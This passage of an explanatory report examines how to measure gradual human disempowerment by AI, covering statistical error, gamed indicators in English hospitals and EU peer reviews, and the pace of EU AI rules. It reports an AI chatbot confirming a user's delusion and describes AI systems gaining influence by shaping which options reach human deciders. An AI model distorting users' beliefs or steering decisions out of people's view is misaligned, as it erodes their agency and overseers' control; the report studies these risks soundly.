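| 1 | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 25 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 0.28 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.06 points | 2.8 points |

With the shared mistake, the 400 offices have an error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the fall they are looking for. Adding another 9,600 offices would not noticeably reduce that error.

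An error that grows steadily is worse. If staff log enough extra spelling corrections to add 0.5 points to the reported share each year, that share will stay at 10% while the true share falls.

### Work that moves between sectors

Suppose people settle 80% of the decisions in public offices and 20% of those in online services, where software settles the rest. If each sector makes half of all decisions, people settle half of the total:

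0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

Ten years later, public offices make only 20% of the decisions and online services make 80%:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

People's share has dropped by 18 points, although every local report is accurate and none shows a change. To find the drop, someone has to know how many decisions each sector makes. To judge how much it matters, they also have to know what the decisions are about. The drop would matter much less if most of the online decisions were about which messages to treat as spam.

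### Changes that no office reports

Suppose a government raises €60 billion of its €100 billion annual revenue from taxes on wages. Ten years later, wage taxes still bring in €60 billion, but taxes on AI companies have lifted total revenue to €150 billion, so the share from wages has fallen from 60% to 40%. The government would depend less on its workers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but local tax offices would report the same wage tax receipts as before, and the extra revenue would look like good news.

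The people who lose influence may also be missing from the reports. Complaints can alert an authority, but people are unlikely to complain about an AI system if they don't know it was involved. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to give people notice and a way to opt out. Its replacement instructions of April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the agencies' inventories of AI systems, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina state agencies had a duty to give notice, but the people affected had no right to insist on it. They also observed that diffuse harms rarely produce an organised group that can press for a remedy.

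### Counting how much people use AI

Kulveit and colleagues proposed economic, cultural and political indicators, including AI's share of economic output, the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation, which could show whether people can still follow and influence it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers some figures about AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

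Many such figures measure how much people use AI, but people who use it more do not always have less influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that programmers who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. It suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews with users, and lists rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment. In the example of the four cities, City A would have had the same adoption figure as the others, because all four used AI to prepare their welfare decisions.

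### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude showed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to measure disempowerment directly in individual conversations. Their study, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

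The researchers considered a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions did not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

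Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These two figures are probably underestimates, because many people would never return to the conversation to describe what happened.

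The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers started using Claude.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this problem when they applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to look for a trend. Moderate or severe potential had become more common. High-risk subjects had grown more popular, but the rate had also risen within those subjects, so the changing mix of subjects could not explain the whole increase.

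The trend is still hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may report them, and emotional conversations would then make up more of the sample. People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, so customer satisfaction surveys could be misleading. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future, also treats thumbs-up ratings as insufficient. It recommends randomised trials, which could show whether changing an assistant's behaviour affects its users.

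The study's enormous sample made chance errors very small, with a 95% confidence interval for distorted beliefs of 0.045% to 0.052%, but a mistake in how the rating model applied the term "distorted" would affect every conversation. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose test on a four-level scale. The researchers acknowledged that the ratings were imperfect and that they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. They published their instructions to the rating model, so other AI companies could apply the same method to their own conversations.

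Results from individual conversations also leave out much of what makes a society responsive to people. A welfare claimant might understand the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no way to change a decision. *Who's in Charge?* notes that gradual disempowerment is more structural and permanent than the effects the paper measured. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves open the question of when effects on individuals add up to a loss of influence over institutions.

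### Labour's share of income

Official statistics cover part of what local reports leave out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay and benefits for American workers were 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If AI were replacing paid work across the economy, this share should be one of the first statistics to reflect it.

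The recent figures also show how a single revision can shift a whole series. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.8%, then the lowest on record. In September, the agency revised its figures back to 2021 to reflect new national accounts. The second-quarter figure must have gone up, because the third quarter is now the lowest on record. Comparing the two headlines would therefore wrongly suggest that the share had risen. Similarly, the agency announced a record low of 54.1% in May, after announcing a lower figure in January. It explained that it had since revised the January figure, as reported in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. Comparing quarters within a single release avoids most of this problem.

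The cause of the decline is harder to establish. Labour's share has been falling for decades, for reasons such as weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). AI may have contributed recently, but its effect can't be measured from the overall share alone. The share also measures income, which is only one source of influence.

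### Asking workers how much influence they have

Since long before the current wave of AI, British researchers have used the Skills and Employment Survey to ask employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. The proportion who said they had a great deal of influence fell from 62% in 1992 to 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024, according to WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*.

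The decline is much too large to be chance. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues) reports sample sizes of 3,200 for 2012 and 2,824 for 2024. If these were simple random samples, the error in the change would be about 1.3 points, while the fall was 10 points. The survey's more complicated sampling makes the true error somewhat larger. Only 32% of the people selected for the latest survey took part, so it could also be biased if those who refused had different jobs.

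To avoid a shared error, Gallie and colleagues used only face-to-face interviews when comparing the latest survey with earlier years. Some people had answered the latest survey online, and people may answer the same question differently on a screen. WISERD, a Welsh research institute, reports that the 2024 survey ran both online and face to face so that researchers could explore how the method affects the answers.

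A shift towards less skilled jobs doesn't seem to explain the recent fall either, because influence over tasks declined among both higher- and lower-skilled workers between 2017 and 2024. AI can't explain most of the long decline, since almost two thirds of it happened before 2012, and even the later part coincided with Brexit and the pandemic. Although the survey is good evidence that people have lost influence at work, it provides little evidence about the cause.

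It also found a wide gap between being consulted and having influence. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28% thought they had much say over decisions that affected their work. Meetings had become more common since 2017 while influence had declined. A regulator that counted meetings, or human signatures on AI decisions, could record an improvement while people's influence fell.

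Few countries can make such long comparisons. The EU Labour Force Survey included a one-off set of questions on job autonomy in 2022, which produced comparable figures across the EU. SOLAS's *Job autonomy amongst workers in Ireland and the EU* (2024) uses these figures for Ireland. The figures could become a baseline if governments asked the same questions again.

### What could serve as a reference condition?

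A river's undisturbed state can serve as a reference condition, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that for society "we lack external reference points". Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises a deeper problem with their argument. If institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues assume, people have less influence to lose, and policies designed to preserve it may fail.

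One option is to measure the loss against the goals people had before AI affected them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with the advice, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 70 out of 100 alone and reaches 60 with the AI, the index is 10. The paper leaves out the possibility that the advice changes the person's goals. If it did, they might rate the same result at 80, and their own opinion would no longer reveal the loss.

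A whole society would often be wrong to keep its original goals. Voters may decide that officials have too much discretion and that software would treat claimants more fairly. Officials would lose influence, but through a decision in which voters exercised their own. An index tied to the goals of 2020 would record every such decision as a loss, but constantly updating it to the latest goals would prevent it from ever recording a loss.

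A better reference point would keep the measurements fixed but let people revise their judgement of them. A statistical office could keep repeating the measurements it made in a chosen year. For each change, a public review could examine whether the people affected knew about it, had a real chance to oppose it and could still reverse it. If city officials had handed decisions to software after an open vote, and the city had kept enough trained staff to take them back, the reviewers might accept the change. They would have more reason to object if the software had ended up making the decisions because officials ran out of time to read the files.

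No single institution should control both the goals and the record. A parliament has the best claim to decide which choices should stay with people, but a government that depends less on its citizens might welcome a definition that hides that fact. AI companies and experts also have their own interests. Parliament could therefore set the goals, an independent statistical office could keep the old figures, and a panel including randomly chosen citizens could review what the changes meant. Parliament could overrule the panel, but only in public, and it could not rewrite the earlier results.

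### Can anyone put a number on influence?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) argue in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the American research institute RAND, that this erosion can be measured across many kinds of decision. They focus on "decisive coalitions", the groups that can settle an outcome if they agree, and propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in the smallest ones.

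In a committee of five people that votes by majority, for example, any three members can settle a question. That gives ten possible groups of three, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, the committee's rules and size stay the same, but only one of the ten groups has no AI in it. People can then decide without an AI's vote only if all three of them agree.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe how AI could gain power by shaping which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system drafted every proposal for an all-human committee, counting seats would not reveal the loss of human influence. Similarly, City A's officials sign every decision, so they would appear to be in control on paper even though they almost never use their power to decide. Someone still has to investigate how people decide in practice, and according to the study, no widely accepted measures exist yet.

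Critics of a single index of human influence have a good case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as shorthand, and it acknowledges that any assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. An average score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has some influence, or one where half the people have full influence and the rest have none.

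One person's loss of influence can also be another's gain. Software that limits a manager's discretion might protect staff from favouritism. When a welfare official loses the power to refuse a claim, the claimant may gain influence. Adding their scores together would hide who gained and who lost, which is what people would want to argue about.

This argument is strong against a single national score but much weaker against measuring particular things. People who disagree about how much discretion officials should have can still agree that City A's officials spend 40 seconds on each case. Unemployment and poverty are contested too, and governments publish several measures of each. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes a similar approach to armed forces. It calls for a clear definition of gradual disempowerment, after which repeated measurements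 might detect a loss of influence before people have given up their authority.

### What to add to local reports

National statistics are the obvious way to detect both shifts in the mix of decisions and changes that no office reports. A statistical office could estimate how many decisions each sector makes and publish the overall figure twice, first using the current mix and then using the mix from a fixed year. In the earlier example, the first figure would fall from 50% to 32% while the second stayed at 50%, showing that the drop came entirely from work moving between sectors. The office could also publish the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work, and repeat a survey like the British one every few years.

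Repeated samples judged by a fixed rule would deal with much of the shared error. Suppose an independent team draws 2,500 cases at random each year from all 400 welfare offices and decides, by a written definition that never changes, whether an official really altered the AI's proposal. For a share that falls from 10% to 7.5%, the error of the change would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 2,500 + 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 points

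The fall of 2.5 points is about three times this error, so the team would detect it from 2,500 cases a year. The 400 offices could not detect it, even though they read more than 22,000 cases in total, because of their shared mistake. Their reports would still be useful, since a national sample includes only about six cases from each office and can't explain what happened there.

The team's standards could drift, so each year it should judge the same few hundred old files, mixed in with the new ones. If its verdicts on the old files change, its standards have probably changed. Some members may start to remember the files, so the team would need new members from time to time and a large enough stock of old files to rotate.

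Independent panels could then examine what the figures mean and look for effects that nobody has thought to count. They should include people subject to the decisions, such as claimants and job applicants, because experts may miss what these people experience. A panel's estimates are a poor substitute for measurements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about a range of risks, including the loss of human agency. One expert assigned primary responsibility for that risk to users, and another to AI developers. Such surveys can reveal disagreements worth investigating, but experts who have read the same few studies may share the same mistakes.

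The teams that judge the cases would also have to work without AI, or at least record when they used it. Kolt and colleagues cite research on people hired to label data for AI systems who instead pass the work to other AI models. If the teams did the same, their decisions could slowly begin to match those of the software they were supposed to check.

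## How do indicators get gamed and peer reviews become rituals?

The 400 welfare offices in the earlier example miscounted by accident. Once a manager's job or budget depends on a figure, people also have reasons to distort it.

Suppose a ministry decides that officials must change at least 5% of the proposals their AI system makes. An office can reach 5% without judging claims any better. It can shift effort to the measured task, for instance by taking staff off the phones to look for proposals to change. It can define "change" so loosely that correcting a postcode counts. It can also reclassify claims its officials never read as "automatic", so that they drop out of the total. Peer reviewers from other offices might notice, but they may keep quiet if their own offices are due for review next year.

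### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s, several central banks tried to steer the economy by setting targets for measures of the money supply that had seemed to predict it well. The predictions then failed, and they failed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart drew a law from this experience: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", according to his own account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns relationships that are real, not coincidental, but that hold only under the institutions that existed when people collected the data.

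The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from studying social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that it would be more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law can apply even if everyone behaves honestly, because people who adapt to a target may break its link with whatever it used to predict. Under Campbell's law, the target can also damage the work itself. One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that police solved. Some burglars could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes counted as solved but left the police with a worse idea of who had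 committed them.

### Targets in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) examined a system of targets in England's National Health Service. From 2001, the government gave each hospital or ambulance organisation, known as a trust, a single published rating based on about 50 measures. Trusts received between zero and three stars, and the final ratings were published in July 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provided a rough comparison.

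The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. At the end of March 2003, almost none of the patients waiting for planned hospital treatment in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients got through the emergency department within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said that they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so part of the improvement was probably real.

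Trusts had found many ways to improve their figures:

- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times. Honest times would tail off gradually, but these had a spike at eight minutes.
- The share of calls that ambulance trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which made their results hard to compare.
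- Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when inspectors measured waiting times.
- Some kept patients in ambulances outside the building until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival.
- A target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

In the worst example, an eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

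Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically checked the data. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three. In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. These studies looked for different kinds of gaming, so an average would mean little.

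They also found that the star ratings were a poor guide to the quality of care. A study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical results. The targets may still have helped many patients, since long waits had been a problem for 40 years and other approaches had failed. But a regulator that saw only the official figures could not have told which hospitals had improved.

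### Peer review in EU social policy

Since the late 1990s, EU governments have coordinated employment and social policy through the open method of coordination. They agree on common goals, report their progress and review each other's policies, but face no legal penalty for ignoring the results. Sabel and Zeitlin treated the method as one of the main routes to experimentalist governance.

In a typical review, one country presents a policy as "good practice", and officials and experts from other countries discuss it. The EU normally held up to ten such reviews of social policy a year, according to IES's *Peer reviews in EU social protection and social inclusion*. An early study of similar reviews of labour market programmes (Casey and Gold, 2005) found little evidence that countries learned systematically or tried to copy one another, partly because reviewers thought their countries' institutions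 and cultures were too different.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (2012), which two research institutes prepared for the European Commission. The researchers mapped 58 reviews of social policy held between 2004 and 2010, then studied ten in depth, using documents and 171 interviews with participants and other experts. They deliberately included some reviews that seemed to have failed. When an interviewee claimed that a review had changed policy, the researchers looked for a link between the people who attended it and the people who made the change.

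Most participants said they had gained useful information. Fewer than half agreed that a review had contributed to policy debate in their own country. In about 10 to 20 cases each year, a country clearly stated that it intended to use an idea from a review. But among the ten host countries the researchers studied, only Ireland and Norway had improved the policy under review as a result, both very modestly.

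The researchers may have missed some slower effects. Officials described seeing their own policies differently after explaining them to foreigners, and a known problem could become more urgent once outsiders had raised it. These effects are hard to trace, especially because many participants had changed jobs by the time of the study.

The study gives only partial support to the idea that such reviews fail because officials are too polite to one another. Participants rarely attacked the host directly, and in some reviews they left even glaring problems alone. Yet many discussions were frank, including some that the host had planned as a showcase. The larger problem came afterwards. Nobody followed up any of the ten reviews, and the one time the Commission tried to, member states weren't interested. Few people outside the participants' own organisations heard what had happened.

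Sabel and Zeitlin warned that peer review without sanctions could end in "pro forma participation". In electricity, governments that learned nothing risked losing trade or facing new legislation, while in social policy a minister could forget a good discussion without facing similar consequences.

The Commission continued to fund the reviews. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research reports that its partnership organised around 100 events and learning activities on employment and social affairs between 2016 and 2021, and won a contract to organise more until 2026. The number of events shows that the programme was active, but that number can grow even if participants learn nothing.

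### When companies assess themselves

The EU's Digital Services Act combines self-assessment with outside checks for the largest online platforms and search engines. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or children (Article 34). An independent auditor then checks whether they have met their duties (Article 37). The companies publish the results but can remove confidential information.

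Companies and their auditors both have reasons to be cautious. A company that describes a risk frankly gives regulators and critics material to use against it. The company also pays for its audit, so an auditor may worry that harsh findings will make it lose the next contract. It is also easier to confirm that a company followed its own procedure than to judge whether it looked for the right risks. For example, a platform could carefully document how it removes illegal posts while saying little about how its recommendations affect what people read.

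AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these public documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, so it is hard for an outsider to show that they broke a promise. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

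AI safety is a young field with fewer settled methods than aviation, so low scores are partly to be expected. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. But Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, not what the companies did. If governments or investors began to reward high scores, a company could earn many points by writing a better document without changing its practices.

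### How an office could game human oversight

The obvious measures of human oversight are all easy to meet without careful review. If the law requires a person in the decision process, an office can simply supply a signature, as City A did with its 40-second reviews. If the ministry sets a minimum of five minutes per case, officials can leave a file open while they do something else. The recorded times would then bunch just above five minutes, much as the ambulance times bunched at eight.

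Officials could game even the four cities' blind test, in which they decide sampled cases without seeing the AI's proposals. An official who has used the software for years can often guess what it would propose. If managers wanted the test to show fewer disagreements, officials could write down that guess instead of their own judgement.

Incident counts are misleading in a different way, because an office that looks harder for mistakes will usually find more. Suppose City A wrongly refuses 200 claims a year and notices 20 of them, while City B wrongly refuses 80 and notices 40. A ranking by fewest reported mistakes would put City A first, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes as City B.

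A supervisor can correct for this by planting errors. Suppose the supervisor slips 200 deliberately wrong proposals into each city's work and intercepts them before they reach a claimant. City A's officials catch 20 of them and City B's catch 100. The supervisor can then estimate the true number of mistakes:

estimated mistakes = mistakes noticed ÷ share of planted errors caught

City A: 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

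City B: 40 ÷ 0.50 = 80

These estimates are rough and assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. But they rank the cities correctly, and an office can't improve its result by searching less carefully, because it would also catch fewer of the planted errors. It could still lower the estimate by hiding real errors it had found, so someone has to check its records.

### Which remedies help?

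A penalty default can get people to take part, but it does not make them honest. The severe penalties that English hospital managers faced seem to have encouraged both real improvement and cheating. Much depends on what triggers the penalty. Under the star ratings, managers were punished for bad figures and so had a reason to hide them. In the example of the four cities, the fallback applied only to a city that stopped reporting or refused to answer questions, so a city could admit poor results without triggering it.

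Some organisations volunteer bad news even without this protection. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the programme before the government acted. Bevan and Hood worried that such organisations would become rarer under strict targets, as they learned that reporting honestly harmed them.

Reading individual cases makes gaming harder because an office has to invent a convincing reason as well as a number. An office can count a corrected postcode as a change in a spreadsheet, but a visitor who reads the file will see that only the postcode changed. Visits also give staff a chance to talk. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which Bevan and Hood cite, found that inspectors seldom left without a useful tip from an employee. Site visits in the EU's social policy reviews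 similarly often raised questions that the host's presentation had not. The drawback is that visitors can read only a small share of the files.

Random samples make that small share go further. Suppose an office has falsified 10% of its records, and visitors can recognise a false record when they read one. The chance that 30 randomly chosen files include at least one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the office has falsified only 2%, the chance drops to 45%, and the visitors would need to check about 150 files to reach 95%. The visits should also be unannounced. Hospitals that knew when inspectors would measure waiting times could bring in extra staff for those weeks.

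Outsiders can provide checks that peers cannot. In the EU's social policy reviews, campaign groups and other outside organisations often took the lead in raising critical points, and officials valued this. These groups did not expect to host the next review, so they had less reason to be gentle. People who use a service can also check it directly, as when patients' answers about waiting times differed from the official figures. A ministry could ask a random sample of claimants whether anyone had explained the decision on their claim or dealt with their objections. But outsiders have their own interests, and a claimant who lost may judge a fair process harshly.

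None of these remedies alone would have fixed the EU's social policy reviews, because a frank review achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. A simple addition would be to require the host country to publish, within a year, what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions. These replies could become a ritual too, but reviewers could check them at the country's next review.

### Changing the indicators and keeping the trend

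Bevan and Hood also proposed making targets less predictable. Managers would know how the assessment worked and could see all the details afterwards, but would not know in advance exactly what assessors would measure. Bevan and Hood compared this to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

A ministry could publish a list of 12 indicators of human oversight and draw three by lottery at the end of each year. An office that neglected one indicator would have a 75% chance of escaping notice that year, but only a 24% chance of escaping for five years in a row (0.75⁵), so concentrating on a few targets would become a poor strategy.

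Gaming makes a slow loss of human influence harder to detect. A decline of half a percentage point a year shows up only if someone measures the same thing in the same way for years. If the ministry replaces an indicator every time offices learn to game it, each series will end before it shows a trend, but if it never replaces one, the series may continue smoothly while offices get better at producing the right number.

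The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the measures used to judge an office don't have to be the ones used to track society. A measure is safer if nobody's career depends on it. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the city's election results, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted its census figures, which had few. He thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

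A small protected set of measures could follow the same principle. An independent statistical office would collect perhaps five of them in the same way every year and publish only national results. The sample of 2,500 welfare cases described earlier would suit this well. It includes only about six cases from each office, too few to judge the office by, so no office would gain much by distorting its own cases. The ministry could still change the indicators it uses to judge offices as often as it liked.

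The protected measures would also help to expose gaming elsewhere. In this invented example, the ministry begins to reward offices for changing more proposals after the first year:

| Year | Proposals changed, according to offices | Proposals really changed, according to the protected sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 11% | 6.3% |

The two figures nearly agree until the reward begins. After that, the offices report a large improvement that the independent team cannot find when it reads the files. The ministry would have good reason to visit some offices and check what they count as a change.

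Such a set of measures would need protection from the government as well as from the offices, because a minister might gain from a better national figure even though no single office would. Bevan and Hood wrote that a suspicious observer could see the lack of data checks in England as central government's choice not to look for gaming, since it benefited from the reported success. A law could fix the measures and their publication dates for ten years, and require the statistical office to give public reasons for any earlier change. Politicians could still repeal the law, but they would have to do so openly.

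## Can AI rules be revised as fast as AI is deployed?

Honest figures help only if someone changes the rules in time. The delay between a problem and a working rule has four stages. The first, noticing, lasts until someone who could act recognises the problem. The second, agreeing, runs from a formal proposal to a deal on its text. The third, adopting, covers the final votes, signatures and publication, and ends when the rule enters into force. The fourth, applying, is the time people then have to prepare before they must obey the rule.

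### How long did recent AI rules take?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, will apply from December 2027. The table compares this timeline with those of the code of practice for general-purpose models and the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties. The figures are in months, rounded to the nearest half month.

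| Rule | Agreeing | Adopting | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | 31½ | 8 | 40 | 79½ |
| General-purpose code, until the AI Office could enforce the duties behind it | 12 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| Omnibus, postponement of the high-risk duties | 5½ | 2½ | 0 | 8 |

Half of the AI Act's delay comes after its entry into force, so faster legislators could have shortened only the half before it. The code took less time partly because the Act had already settled the duties the code explains.

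The table leaves out the time taken to notice a problem, because few problems have a recorded start date. For the Omnibus, this stage took at least seven months. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission began asking companies and others about difficulties with EU digital rules in April 2025. It proposed the changes on 19 November. The difficulties were easy to see, since technical standards were late and some countries had not yet appointed authorities.

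The Omnibus then moved quickly. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026), and Parliament did so two weeks later. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. That deadline helped, because without a deal companies would have faced duties that many said they could not yet meet. In January, Mondaq reported that the Commission was considering a separate fast-track law for the dates alone. Eight months is therefore probably close to the fastest the EU can legislate.

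For some AI systems, the applying stage will last much longer than the table suggests. If a provider sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. City A, whose officials spend 40 seconds on each welfare claim, could keep using its existing software until then, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act.

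EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights and human-rights groups, argues that this exemption gives providers a reason to rush systems onto the market before the deadline. AI software changes often, so many providers might lose the exemption at their next major update. But some might put off an improvement to keep it.

### Capability and use change at different speeds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling about every 4.2 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the estimate covers tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If that rate held while the EU was passing the Omnibus, which took 8.2 months, the tasks became about four times as long:

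growth = 2^(8.2 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 3.9

AI use grew far more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, a factor of 1.2, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

The first figure depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling took seven months, growth over the same period would be 2.3 times. The estimate also relies on tests by METR, a research organisation that considers its own results unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours. The best models had reached that length by May 2026, so nobody can confirm that the trend continued through the summer. Success in a test also doesn't show that a hospital or bank would trust a model with the same work.

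The adoption figure has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a lot of change. A firm counts once whether one employee uses a chatbot or the firm uses AI to settle every customer complaint. The figure also leaves out government offices and Europe. If 400 welfare offices already use the same AI software, one update could change overnight how they all decide claims, without changing the share of offices using AI.

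Even so, detailed rules about what models can do may be out of date before they apply, whereas there is more time to write and revise rules about how institutions use AI. At four percentage points every eight months, the share of American firms using AI would take nearly five years to rise from 22% to 50%. In that period, legislators could revise a workplace rule several times if they worked at the speed of the Omnibus, but could not finish one revision at the speed of the AI Act.

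### Acting too early or too late

New technology develops faster than the laws and ethical oversight meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert called this the "pacing problem" in the subtitle of a 2011 book. Legislating faster does not fully solve the problem, because legislators who act early may not know what to prevent. The British scholar David Collingridge described this trade-off in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

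As Xavier explains, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting early may entrench a badly designed rule, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the choice between regulating early and waiting for certainty. They accept that early regulators often worry about the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. But they argue that waiting is also a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. They think the dilemma seems severe because people assume regulators get only one attempt.

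Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore want regulators to be humble about what they know and to keep learning after a rule takes effect. Regulators would gather evidence throughout a rule's life, adjust the rule, and check whether their own methods of learning work. This is close to experimentalist governance, although they do not say in the essay who would compare local results. They admit that the approach is hard to put into practice, because agreeing on a rule often takes great effort and institutions then prefer to leave it alone.

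Their answer works well if a later correction can still repair the damage. But some losses become harder to repair every year, so whether the correction comes in time depends on the total delay.

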